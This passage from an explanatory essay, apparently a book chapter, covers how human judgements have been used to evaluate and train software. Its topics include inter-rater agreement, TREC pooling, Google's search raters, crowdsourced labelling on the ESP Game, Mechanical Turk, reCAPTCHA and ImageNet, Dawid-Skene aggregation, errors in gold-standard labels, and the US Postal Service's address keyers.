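kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance-corrected agreement equals 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two assessors read the same 100 documents, each marks 10 as relevant to a question, and they give the same answer on 88.

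| | Second assessor: relevant | Second assessor: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: relevant | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First assessor: not relevant | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If each assessor had picked 10 of the 100 documents at random, both would mark a given document relevant with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would mark it not relevant with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would agree on 82% of the documents by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Most of their agreement was on documents that both marked not relevant. Of the 16 documents that at least one assessor marked relevant, both marked only four relevant.

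The same calculation gives a rough kappa for the MYCIN experts. They accepted 53.5% of the prescriptions, so two experts who accepted that share at random would agree about 50% of the time. The experts actually agreed 59.1% of the time, which makes kappa only about 0.18.

The scores could still distinguish a student from a specialist, because each combined 80 judgements. Disagreement among the experts pushes scores closer together, which makes it easier for a program to look as good as a person. If experts agreed only as often as they disagreed, every prescriber would get around 40 favourable judgements out of 80, however good or bad the treatments were.

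### Which documents are relevant?

People who tested search systems collected far more judgements than the MYCIN team and studied disagreement more thoroughly. Their methods go back to Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, England. In the late 1950s, librarians were arguing about the best way to index documents, mostly on philosophical grounds. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) reports that Cleverdon had experts in four rival indexing schemes compete on the same material.

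Earlier researchers had found it very difficult to get groups of judges to agree on which documents were relevant to a question. Cleverdon avoided the problem by asking a document's author what question had prompted the work. An indexing scheme succeeded if it found that document. One of the four schemes rose from last to first after the researchers changed the layout of its card index, so practical details seemed to matter at least as much as the principles in dispute.

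Critics complained that the questions were unrealistic and that finding one known document was a poor test. The test also measured only *recall*, the share of all the relevant documents that a search finds, and not *precision*, the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Searchers want both, since a search that returned the whole library would have perfect recall but be useless. If a library has 20 relevant documents and a search returns 25 documents, of which 15 are relevant, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%.

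For the second set of Cranfield tests, which ended in 1966, Cleverdon removed the source documents from the collection and had people judge relevance after all. One judge decided for each question, and Cleverdon did not try to get several judges to agree. The tests showed that searching for combinations of ordinary words, almost unaltered, worked better than the artificial indexing languages, which many people at the time found shocking.

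In a 1968 study of Medlars, a medical search service in the United States, the researchers who had asked the questions judged the results. People who discussed their request with a search expert face to face got worse results than those who sent it by letter. The study's explanation was that writing a letter forced people to think about what they needed, whereas in an interview the expert tended to switch too quickly to the system's vocabulary. The service changed its training as a result.

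### Judging one document in 300

The second Cranfield collection had 1,400 documents, so a determined team could look for nearly all the relevant ones. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, used collections hundreds of times larger. In its 1999 round, judging each of about 525,000 documents against all 50 search topics would have required more than 26 million judgements.

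TREC used a shortcut called pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975. For each topic, the organisers merge the top documents from every competing system, for example the top 100, into one list. They remove duplicates and sort the list by document number, so the order doesn't reveal which system found a document or how highly that system ranked it. An assessor then judges everything on the list, and the organisers count every other document as not relevant. In 1999 pooling reduced the work to 86,830 judgements, about 1,700 for each topic, or one document in 300.

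This shortcut could be unfair to a later system that finds relevant documents nobody has judged. Voorhees and two colleagues tested for this more than 20 years later by running five newer searches, including three that used neural networks, on the 1999 collection. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents and found only 158 new relevant ones, which hardly changed the ranking of the systems.

Pooling works less well in much larger collections. A broad topic may have thousands of documents that contain its obvious words, and these can fill the top 100 places in every system's list. The pool then misses relevant documents that use different words, and a system that finds those documents gets no credit for them.

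### Different judges, nearly the same ranking

Pooling determines which documents the assessor reads, but the scores still depend on one person's opinion of them. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, pointed out that researchers had long known such opinions varied widely but had hardly studied how the variation affected their test results.

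Voorhees studied this question using 48 topics from TREC's fourth round. She obtained three independent sets of judgements for each topic and ranked the competing systems using different combinations of them. She also tried counting a document as relevant if any assessor had chosen it, and then only if all of them had. The assessors disagreed a great deal. A class blog on her work, *voorhees 2001* (2013), quotes a mean overlap of 0.301 among three assessors, where overlap is the number of documents all of them marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them did. But Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that the different judgements produced very highly correlated rankings.

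Assessors can disagree about which documents are relevant and still rank two systems in the same order. Suppose a strict assessor accepts only documents that answer the question directly, and a lenient one accepts anything on the subject. Among each system's first ten results, the strict assessor accepts five from system A and three from system B, while the lenient one accepts nine and six. Precision roughly doubles with the lenient assessor, but system A scores higher with both. Less regular disagreements tend to cancel out over dozens of topics.

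The stability therefore applies to comparisons between systems, not to the scores themselves. A precision score of 50% means little unless you know who judged the results. The ranking could also change if an assessor's preferences favoured one system's way of searching, because averaging over more topics would not remove that bias.

TREC's later tests of question-answering programs show how the stability can weaken. Kendall's tau, a common measure of the similarity of two rankings, is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For short factual questions, assessors disagreed on half of the answers that at least one of them thought had some merit. Often one called an answer right and another called it inexact. Tau was still above 0.9, so fewer than one in 20 pairs of systems changed order.

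Definition questions, such as "What is a golden parachute?", gave a tau of 0.848, so about one pair in 13 changed places. The set of questions mattered too. Researchers needed a gap of more than 0.1 between two systems' scores to keep the risk of picking the wrong winner below 5%. Voorhees also notes that search results depend more on the topic than on the system, so a test with few topics can easily mislead.

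### Google's search raters

Google used the same basic approach to decide whether to change its search engine. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, reports that Google has more than 10,000 "search quality raters". They have to study a rulebook of more than 160 pages and pass a test on it before they start.

For each proposed change, Google samples perhaps a few hundred queries. Raters see two pages of results for each query, one from the current search engine and one from the version with the change. They grade every result on how well it meets the likely need behind the query and how much they can trust its source. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider whether the instructions are easy to follow, then look up whether the author has a reputation as a cook.

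Google combines these grades to compare the two versions of the search engine, and the result helps it decide whether to adopt the change. The grades do not directly affect a page's position, so a rater who dislikes a website does not push it down the results. The search engine covers hundreds of billions of pages that keep changing, and 10,000 people could grade only a tiny part of them. But if raters consistently prefer results from a certain kind of source, Google will tend to adopt changes that favour such sources, and these changes affect pages that no rater has seen.

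In 2019 Google ran 62,937 side-by-side experiments with raters and made about 3,600 changes to its search engine. One change may go through several experiments, so the share of ideas that failed can't be calculated from these figures.

TREC's assessors could differ over what counted as relevant, whereas Google wants its raters to apply one definition. According to a later Google post, the company revises its rulebook when raters find a concept especially difficult. In 2020, for example, it added advice on when a dictionary or encyclopedia entry is a useful result. Such rules probably make raters agree more, but they may not reflect what users want. Google also runs live experiments, in which it shows a change to a small share of users and records whether they click on it or scroll past. It ran more than 17,000 of these in 2019. Clicks are imperfect evidence too, since people may click on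 a misleading headline, but clicks do not depend on Google's definition of quality.

### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its program had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English. The team meant that raters' scores for the program's translations did not differ significantly from their scores for human ones. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who graded one sentence at a time, as Carroll's raters had.

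Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because careless or inconsistent grading also hides differences. Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk gave the same translations to professional translators and asked which version conveyed the Chinese better. With single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. With whole documents, they chose the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. A translation can call the same person or company by different names in consecutive sentences, which a rater can notice only by reading both.

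Antonio Toral and three colleagues also re-examined the claim in 2018. They found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. Carroll had found the reverse with his two groups, but in the 1960s any educated reader could see that the machine's English was bad. By 2018 the remaining errors were often in the meaning, and finding them took skill in both languages. Some of the Chinese test articles had also been translated from English, which made them easier for the program. With articles originally written in Chinese, Toral's group found that the program had not reached parity.

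To judge a claim like Microsoft's, a reader has to know who the raters were and what they saw. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, checked how often research papers on language technology report this. They examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details after comparing it with people on 72 tasks.

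The comparison also shows how raw agreement can overstate reliability. Two people who read the same paper recorded the same details 79.2% of the time, but their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was only 0.585. The model matched the agreed answers about as well as the readers matched each other. People disagreed mostly when a paper was vague, for example about how expert its raters were.

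Papers described how they recruited people for 90.4% of the tasks and gave some account of their expertise for 86.5%. They mentioned training for only 18.7% and how well the raters knew the language for 24.0%, and they released the instructions for 34.1%. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mentioned human judgement in their titles or abstracts, and such papers probably describe it more fully than most. Reporting improved over the period, but studies that used people to evaluate a system consistently gave less detail than those that used them to build a dataset.

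## How did thousands of workers' labels become training data?

Training a program usually takes far more human judgements than grading one. A small staff of trained linguists labelled the Penn Treebank. But image-recognition programs needed examples of thousands of kinds of object, and no university could have trained enough staff to label them. In the 2000s, researchers and companies began to split this work into tasks that took seconds and give them to strangers online. They couldn't supervise these people, so they decided which labels to keep mainly by comparing several people's answers.

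### A game for two strangers

The ESP Game went online in August 2003. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes how the game paired two players at random and showed them the same picture. Their only task was to type the same word without communicating, and the picture was all they had in common. If one player typed "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other typed "handbag" and "purse", the game recorded "purse" as a label and moved on. Each pair had two and a half minutes and won a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures.

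The first word players agreed on became a "taboo" word the next time the picture appeared, so later pairs had to agree on a different one. When pairs kept giving up on a picture, the game retired it. Players could have cheated by agreeing beforehand to type "a" every time, so the game did not pair players who had the same internet address, and it could replace a partner with a recording of an earlier game.

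In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. To test the labels, the researchers showed 20 pictures, each with six labels, to 15 people who had not played the game. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to somebody who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture.

The test did not measure how specific the labels were. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) objected in *ImageNet* that players mostly typed everyday words such as "bird" instead of "sparrow", and that the label "bank" could mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. The scoring encouraged general words, because a player who recognised a sparrow was more likely to match her partner by typing "bird". Taboo words helped only after earlier players had used up the obvious answers.

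### Amazon's marketplace

Amazon came to crowd work because its website had tens of thousands of duplicate product pages. Its engineers tried to write a program to remove them and gave up. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, a manager named Venky Harinarayan then patented a way to split such a job between a computer and many people. The computer would send each person a small piece, such as 100 product pages for can openers, and collect the duplicates they found.

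The system worked well inside the company, and in 2005 Amazon opened it to outside customers as Mechanical Turk. The name comes from an 18th-century chess-playing machine that had a human player hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos called the workers "artificial artificial intelligence". Customers, called requesters, post small tasks with a price for each. Workers choose tasks, do them on their own computers and submit answers, which the requesters evaluate. Requesters see a number instead of each worker's name.

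Researchers could now buy thousands of labels without hiring anybody, but they knew little about who had supplied them. Workers could also earn more per hour by clicking without looking. To check the labels, requesters commonly gave the same item to several workers or mixed in items whose answers they already knew.

### One known word and one unknown

The people who labelled words for reCAPTCHA were trying to use websites. A CAPTCHA is a test that keeps automated programs off a website by making visitors type distorted characters. According to *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, people solved more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day in 2008. The researchers replaced the random characters with words that computers had failed to read in scanned books and newspapers.

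Two text-recognition programs read each page. If they read a word differently, or produced something that was not in an English dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious. It then showed that word to a website visitor beside a *control word*, whose answer it already had. Both words were distorted and in random order, so the visitor did not know which was which. If she typed the control word correctly, the system let her through and recorded her other answer as a guess at the suspicious word.

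Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people could therefore settle a word if one of the programs agreed with them; otherwise, three people had to agree. When the first three people agreed and both programs had been wrong, the word became a control word for later visitors, so the system kept producing new test questions that the programs could not answer. Two human answers settled 68% of the words. About 4% needed six or more answers or turned out to be unreadable.

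The researchers tested reCAPTCHA on 50 *New York Times* articles published between 1860 and 1970. It transcribed 99.1% of the 24,080 words correctly, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. This matched the accuracy that professional transcription services promise when they type a text twice, as the punched-card operators did. In its first year, reCAPTCHA deciphered over 440 million suspicious words, and visitors took no longer to solve it than an ordinary CAPTCHA.

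The 99.1% accuracy figure covers the whole text, most of which visitors never saw. The system typically marked about a quarter of the words as suspicious. If that held for these articles and all 216 errors were among the suspicious words, then 3.6% of those words were wrong, which is still a good result for words that at least one program had failed to read correctly. Two professionals had transcribed the articles to make the answer key, which originally contained 189 errors. The researchers found these by checking where the key differed from a machine's answer, so they would have missed any word that everybody had misread in the same way.

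### Voting on pictures

ImageNet applied repeated voting to photographs. Deng and colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures each for most of the 80,000 noun categories in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. They searched for each category's name on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they added a broader word to some searches, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected over 10,000 candidates per category on average, of which perhaps one in ten showed the right thing.

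Mechanical Turk workers then looked at sets of candidate images with a definition of the category and said whether each image contained, for example, a Burmese cat. Checking a suggested name is much easier than thinking of one, and it avoided the ESP Game's vague labels because the researchers had already chosen and defined the category.

Some categories needed more votes than others, so for each category the researchers first had at least ten workers vote on a random sample of the pictures. They used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the category given any combination of yes and no answers. They then collected votes on each remaining picture only until this probability reached a set threshold.

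| Votes so far | Probability that the picture shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Two yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Three yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| One yes, one no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Two no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.95, for instance, two yes votes would be enough to label an image as a cat, but even three would not be enough to label it as a Burmese cat. The rule saves money by collecting fewer votes for easy categories than for hard ones.

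By 2009 the collection had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. A separate group checked 80 categories and judged that, on average, 99.7% of the pictures were correctly labelled. This figure does not count suitable pictures that the workers had rejected. The checkers may also have shared some of the workers' mistakes, particularly over breeds of cat that few people can tell apart. The labelling eventually involved about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) in *Position*.

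### Why several answers help

If each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and workers' mistakes are independent, a majority of three workers is right about 78% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The same calculation gives 84% for five workers and 90% for nine.

More votes help only if each worker is right more often than wrong. If a question misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of answering correctly, more votes make the result worse.

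| Chance that one worker is right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

An average accuracy of 70% can hide questions of this kind. If every worker labels the same 700 of 1,000 cat pictures correctly but mistakes the breed in the other 300 for Burmese, each worker is 70% accurate. A majority vote is also 70% accurate, however many workers vote, because they all make the same 300 mistakes, like the shared misreadings on the punched cards.

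Real workers fall between these extremes, so researchers had to find out by experiment how many were needed. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tried Mechanical Turk on five tasks that language researchers normally gave to experts, including judging the emotion in a text, deciding how similar two words are, and working out which of two events happened first. They report high agreement between the workers' labels and the experts' existing ones on all five tasks.

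The best-known result comes from the emotion task, in which people scored newspaper headlines for feelings such as anger and joy. On average, it took about four workers' combined scores to match the quality of one expert's. That number does not apply to every task. Most adults can tell whether a headline is sad, so the workers' errors were probably mostly differences in how they used the scale, and averaging reduces those. Combining the judgments of four people who had never studied bacteria would not match the judgment of one specialist in the MYCIN experiment. Giving more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers also improved the labels on two of the tasks.

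### Finding the careful worker

A requester may have no known answers to test workers with. The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors who question the same patient may record different answers, and often nobody can find out which is correct. Long before crowd work existed, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers.

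Their method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It then alternates between two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern version, also sets out:

1. Treat the current guesses as true, and estimate from them how often each worker gives each answer when the truth is "cat" and when it is "not a cat".
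2. Use these error rates to work out again how probable each answer is for every picture, so that reliable workers count for more.

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the second step, the probability that the true answer is *c* is proportional to

(how common *c* is) × (the chance that worker 1 would answer as she did if *c* were true) × (the same for worker 2) × …

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same 1,000 pictures, half of which show a cat. Ana is right 95% of the time, while Ben and Carl are careless and right only 60% of the time. The requester doesn't know how accurate each worker is. If the workers' mistakes are independent, their answers should be roughly as follows.

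| Answers | Pictures | Majority is right | Ana is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 350 | 342 | 342 |
| Ben and Carl outvote Ana | 170 | 18 | 152 |
| Ana and Carl outvote Ben | 240 | 228 | 228 |
| Ana and Ben outvote Carl | 240 | 228 | 228 |
| Total | 1,000 | 816 | 950 |

Majority voting gets 82% of the pictures right, which is worse than using Ana's answers alone. But the workers' patterns of agreement suggest that she is the most accurate, because people who are usually right tend to agree with one another, whereas careless people's mistakes are scattered. Ana agrees with Ben and with Carl on 590 pictures each, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 520.

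The method first compares each worker's answers with the majority vote. By that measure, Ana seems to be right 83% of the time and the others 76%. These figures are too close together because Ben and Carl helped decide the vote, but they still give Ana's answers slightly more weight. On the 170 pictures where the others outvoted her, the estimated probability that she was right rises from zero to 33%. The method then re-estimates everyone's accuracy, and over the next rounds the probability climbs to 43%, 47% and 50%. In the fifth round it passes 50%, and Ana's answer replaces the majority's. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and in this example the accuracy estimates take hundreds of rounds to get close to the true values of 95% and 60%.

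With the final figures, the odds that Ana is right when Ben and Carl both contradict her are about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%. Her answer favours "cat" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Ben's and Carl's answers each favour "not a cat" by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and multiplying their odds gives 2.25 to 1. Dividing 19 by 2.25 gives the 8.4.

The example uses a single accuracy for each worker. The full method keeps separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also use labels from workers who are consistently biased. If a worker says "cat" whenever she sees fur, her "not a cat" labels are much better evidence than her "cat" labels, which mean little.

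*Whose Vote Should Count More*, from 2009, extended the idea by also estimating how difficult each picture is, so a worker loses less credit for a mistake on a picture that confuses nearly everybody. This method gave better labels than majority voting on simulated and real data.

None of these calculations can detect a confusion that most workers share. If Carl copied all his answers from Ben, the two would agree on every picture, and the method would rate them as accurate and Ana as error-prone.

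### Errors in the answer key

Labels that pass this process, or an expert's inspection, become the gold standard, which other researchers may use for decades. The Penn Treebank became the standard test for programs that tag parts of speech. By 2011 such programs matched its tags on slightly over 97% of words, and many researchers believed people could not tag more consistently than that. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning examined a sample of 100 words that his own program had supposedly tagged wrong.

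He judged that the Treebank's tag was plainly wrong in 15.5% of the cases (the half comes from cases he split between two causes). In another 28%, the labellers had been inconsistent because their manual gave no rule. For example, they had tagged "the '30s" about equally often as a number and as a plural noun. The program's errors made up about 2.7% of all words, so only around 0.4% of words had a plainly wrong Treebank tag that showed up as a program error. But flaws in the Treebank's tags accounted for over 40% of the program's remaining "errors", which mattered a lot to anyone trying to improve it.

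Some of the flaws may come from the machine's drafts. Manning suspected that the tagging program used to build the Treebank had often confused past tenses with past participles and that the correctors had failed to notice. An earlier researcher had found that one of the best predictors of a word's tag was who had labelled it.

Manning wrote a couple of hundred rules to repair the most common mistakes, mainly by checking the tags against the Treebank's sentence structures, which its staff had marked more carefully. He then trained and tested his program with and without the repairs.

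| Training tags | Test tags | Words tagged correctly | Sentences with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.28% | 56.79% |
| Original | Repaired | 97.38% | 57.95% |
| Repaired | Original | 97.21% | 55.87% |
| Repaired | Repaired | 97.75% | 62.66% |

Correcting the tags only in the training data lowered the score slightly. The test data still contained the same mistakes, so a program scored higher if it had learned them. A researcher who corrected her training data but used the original test would have concluded that the corrections weren't worth making.

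In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They used a program to flag labels that seemed improbable, then asked Mechanical Turk workers to check those labels. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, and about 6% in the part of ImageNet that researchers use for testing.

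These errors could affect which network looked best. ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, beat the smaller ResNet-18 on the existing ImageNet test, even with corrected labels. But ResNet-18 would come out ahead on the corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by about six percentage points. Larger networks seem to have learned more of the labellers' recurring mistakes, and a network that repeats a wrong label loses a point when somebody corrects it.

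Some of ImageNet's problems come from labels that are correct but incomplete. Workers had to say whether a picture contained a particular object, whatever else was in it. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk, "keyboard" is a correct label, but a test that accepts only that answer will mark "desk" as wrong. Basile and colleagues cite two studies that found ImageNet's majority labels often failed to represent what was in the pictures.

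### Is disagreement noise?

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one true answer and that any other answer is a mistake. Högberg and colleagues dispute this, arguing that people construct every gold standard through a series of choices and could have constructed a different one. In a well-known dataset for sorting mushrooms, for example, somebody put the species of unknown edibility into the "poisonous" class, so later users could not tell which mushrooms were known to be poisonous. Another team trained a program to recognise 14 types of terrain on Mars and got 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into five, a new program scored 92%, but which set of labels is right depends on what the program is for.

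On this view, disagreement can show that an item is ambiguous or that the labellers come from different cultures. ImageNet's builders assumed that workers from 167 countries would understand its categories the same way, and a majority vote discards the disagreements that could test that assumption. Högberg and colleagues want developers to build several gold standards for the same problem and compare how programs perform on each.

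Manning's results support the opposing view, at least for grammar. Many of the disagreements he found came from clear mistakes, and many others from gaps in the manual. He points to a group of linguists who wrote exhaustive tagging rules and agreed on up to 99.3% of words before they discussed their differences. If people stop disagreeing once they have clear instructions, there seems little reason to preserve the earlier disagreement.

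But rules can also produce agreement where there is no fact to agree on. Manning observes that labellers would be perfectly consistent if they always gave the same word the same tag, however it was used. He gives "worth", as in "worth ten dollars", as a hard case. The Treebank's first manual classed it as a preposition, while a later one favoured treating it as an adjective. The word has some features of both, and Manning recommends choosing one tag for convenience without claiming that it is correct. This is reasonable for "worth", since the wrong choice would harm few programs, but it is harder to justify for a label such as "hate speech", where the rule decides whose sense of insult counts.

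Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse. Suppose one labeller in five belongs to a group that recognises a certain phrase as an insult, and the others don't. The calculation will treat the minority's answers as errors and give those labellers less weight on other posts too. Basile and colleagues describe an experiment on hate speech in which researchers kept the individual labels and grouped labellers who made similar judgements. The groups reflected aspects of the labellers' social backgrounds, which a majority vote would have hidden.

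In answer to objections, Högberg and colleagues argue that experts cannot simply record the facts, because medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. They accept that more data might improve a program but say it would not solve the problem, since somebody would still have chosen what to collect and how to label it. They think documenting all these choices is worth the work because developers need to know where they can rely on a dataset.

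These are good reasons to describe a dataset more carefully, but a developer still needs a way to decide which disagreements to keep. A worker who clicks "yes" on every picture also disagrees with her colleagues, but her answers are not useful. Basile and colleagues, who favour keeping individual labels, acknowledge that separating opinion from carelessness is an unsolved problem and that a program is harder to test without a single correct answer.

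Researchers can sometimes tell from the pattern of answers whether people disagreed because of a slip, an ambiguous item or a real difference of opinion. Slips should be scattered, while an ambiguous item should divide even careful people. If opinions really differ, the same people should disagree in the same way on similar items. Seeing these patterns takes a lot of votes. Basile and colleagues suggest asking at least 12 people each yes-or-no question to get a statistically convincing majority. ImageNet saved money by collecting no more votes than it needed to accept an image, so if two quick yes votes were enough for a picture of a cat, nobody can know whether the next ten people would have disagreed.

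## What happened to the people who did what the machine could not?

Even a well-trained program cannot decide some cases, and somebody has to settle them before the letter can go out or the customer can pay. The US Postal Service hired tens of thousands of people to read addresses its machines could not. It described the work as temporary, but thirty years later hundreds of people were still doing it. Some private companies similarly relied on people but sold the service as automatic and would not say how much of the work people did.

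### How an unreadable envelope got its barcode

At mail plants in the 1990s, an optical character reader, a program that recognises printed or written characters, tried to read the address from a picture of each envelope. If it failed, a second program, the remote computer reader, tried. According to GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the second program used the same basic technology but had more time for each image. The Postal Service expected it to reduce the need for people to key in addresses by about 25%.

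If both programs fail, the plant keeps the envelope and sends the image over a telephone line to a remote encoding centre, perhaps in another state. An employee called a keyer sees the address on her screen and types the missing parts, following rules for shortening them to save keystrokes. Her answer goes back to the plant, which prints a barcode on the envelope so that machines can sort it. *Key player*, a USPS profile of one employee, gives the typical pace as about 900 images and 7,150 keystrokes an hour, or about four seconds and eight keystrokes for each address.

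The keyer saw only the addresses that the programs failed to read. If a program confidently misread "Elm Street" as "Elk Street", she never saw the image. Sometimes a plant required only part of the barcode, which was quicker to key but made the letter more expensive to sort later. GAO noted that this could raise a centre's measured productivity while adding to costs elsewhere, much as ALPAC's unedited translations had left work for their readers.

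### Thirty years of temporary work

Contractors ran the first two test sites in 1991. The Salt Lake City centre, which opened in 1994, is usually called the first because it was the first that the Postal Service ran itself. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) says that the newspaper reported at the opening that the centre was expected to last ten years. Within three years there were 55 centres, and in 1997 they processed 19 billion images.

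In 1991 the Postal Service expected better character readers to make keying unnecessary, but by 1995 it planned to use more keying and had no date for ending it. GAO reported in February 1995 that postal automation was behind schedule and saving less than expected. The Postal Service began consolidating its keying centers in 1999, and by 2014 only the one in Salt Lake City was left.

Published figures for the work differ widely, mainly because they come from different years. The table's daily figures for 1997 and 2015 are annual totals divided by 365, and every row after the first covers only Salt Lake City.

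| Date | Staff | Images a day |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | About 32,000 at the peak | 52 million (1997) |
| 2015 | Over 1,600 | 5.5 million |
| 2021 | Not given | 4.7 million |
| Undated employee profile | About 1,070 | 4.2 million |
| July 2022 | About 870 | 3 million |
| April 2024 | Over 730 | 2.3 million |

The peak of 32,000 comes from The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. It is compatible with GAO's estimate that 23 billion images a year would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 operators, because GAO counted only hours at the keyboard and many keyers worked part-time.

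The machines' success rates also measure different things. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009) says the equipment could read only 2% of handwritten addresses when the centres opened. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) says the machines could read fewer than half of all addresses, printed and handwritten, in the 1990s and about 99% in 2024.

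### Why some of the work remained

The number of images fell by about 96% between 1997 and 2024. The programs improved, and people sent far fewer handwritten letters. But even a 1% failure rate leaves a lot of mail, because the total is so large. If the machines failed on exactly 1% of addresses, 2.3 million images a day would mean they were handling about 230 million addresses a day.

The Salt Lake Tribune gave the success rate for letters as 99% in 2016, and the Postal Service gave the same rounded figure for addresses in 2024. The failure rate could still have fallen by more than half between those years, because 98.6% and 99.4% both round to 99%. Letters were only part of the work. In 2016 the machines could read 80% of packages, and Salt Lake City had taken over difficult jobs from the centres that closed, such as change-of-address mail. Later it also processed customs declarations.

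The addresses that remained were harder because the machines were already reading the easy ones. Barbara Batin, the centre's manager, told The Postal Record that the keyers' images took longer to decipher. Some had illegible handwriting, while others were neatly printed but had the city above the person's name or a house number split over two lines. One envelope was addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would know the house.

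Even so, keyers did not become slower. GAO found that postal keyers averaged 729 images an hour in 1994 and 1995, while the 2022 average was 879. Better software and practice may have made up for the harder images. The earlier average also includes time when plants sent too few images to keep the keyers busy, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Canada Post sent representatives to see how the Americans did it, then decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. Xerox had taken the same approach with its restricted English. Batin doubted that the Postal Service would follow, because she thought its customers valued handwritten letters.

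### Keyers' pay and prospects

The belief that the work would be temporary shaped the terms of the job. In 1991 the Postal Service decided to give all the keying to contractors, which it estimated would save $4.3 billion over 15 years. Two unions objected, and in 1993 an arbitrator ruled that the Service must first offer the jobs to interested postal employees. The Service then agreed with the American Postal Workers Union to use only its own staff, with career employees working 30% of the hours and cheaper "transitional" employees working the other 70%.

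Transitional keyers earned $9.74 an hour, with Social Security and up to half a day's leave every two weeks. Career keyers sat beside them and did the same work, but started at $11.44 and also had health insurance, a pension, sick leave and up to twice as much annual leave. When there was no work, managers could send transitional staff home without notice.

Over the 36 weeks GAO compared, keying 1,000 images cost $28.18 in the postal centres and $26.61 at the contractors' sites, a difference of 6%. Transitional employees worked 89% of the postal hours. GAO estimated that the gap would have been 14% with the agreed mix of staff and 44% with career employees alone, so using transitional employees made it affordable to keep the work in-house.

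The contractors' keyers were only slightly faster, at 756 images an hour, although the contractors could earn bonuses for exceeding 650 and paid penalties for falling below 640. They also paid penalties for inaccurate work. The postal centres were not yet using the program that measured contractors' errors, so nobody could say which group made fewer mistakes.

The union argued that keying had become permanent, so the original reason for using contractors no longer applied. GAO observed that the same argument could be made against using transitional staff. But when centres closed, workers' prospects depended heavily on their employment status. In 2009 the Postal Service announced that it would close its centre in Glendale, Arizona, in 2010. It promised to move the 227 career employees to other postal jobs, while the 500 part-time temporary workers would get counselling on finding work elsewhere.

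Those who stayed in Salt Lake City had steadier jobs, but the work was monotonous. Keyers took speed and accuracy tests twice a week and worked in silence, but after probation they could listen to music or audiobooks through earphones. Career staff could bid for the shifts they wanted. During the 2015 holiday season, many keyers worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month. Many stayed for decades, often because they liked not having to deal with customers.

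### Three kinds of hidden work

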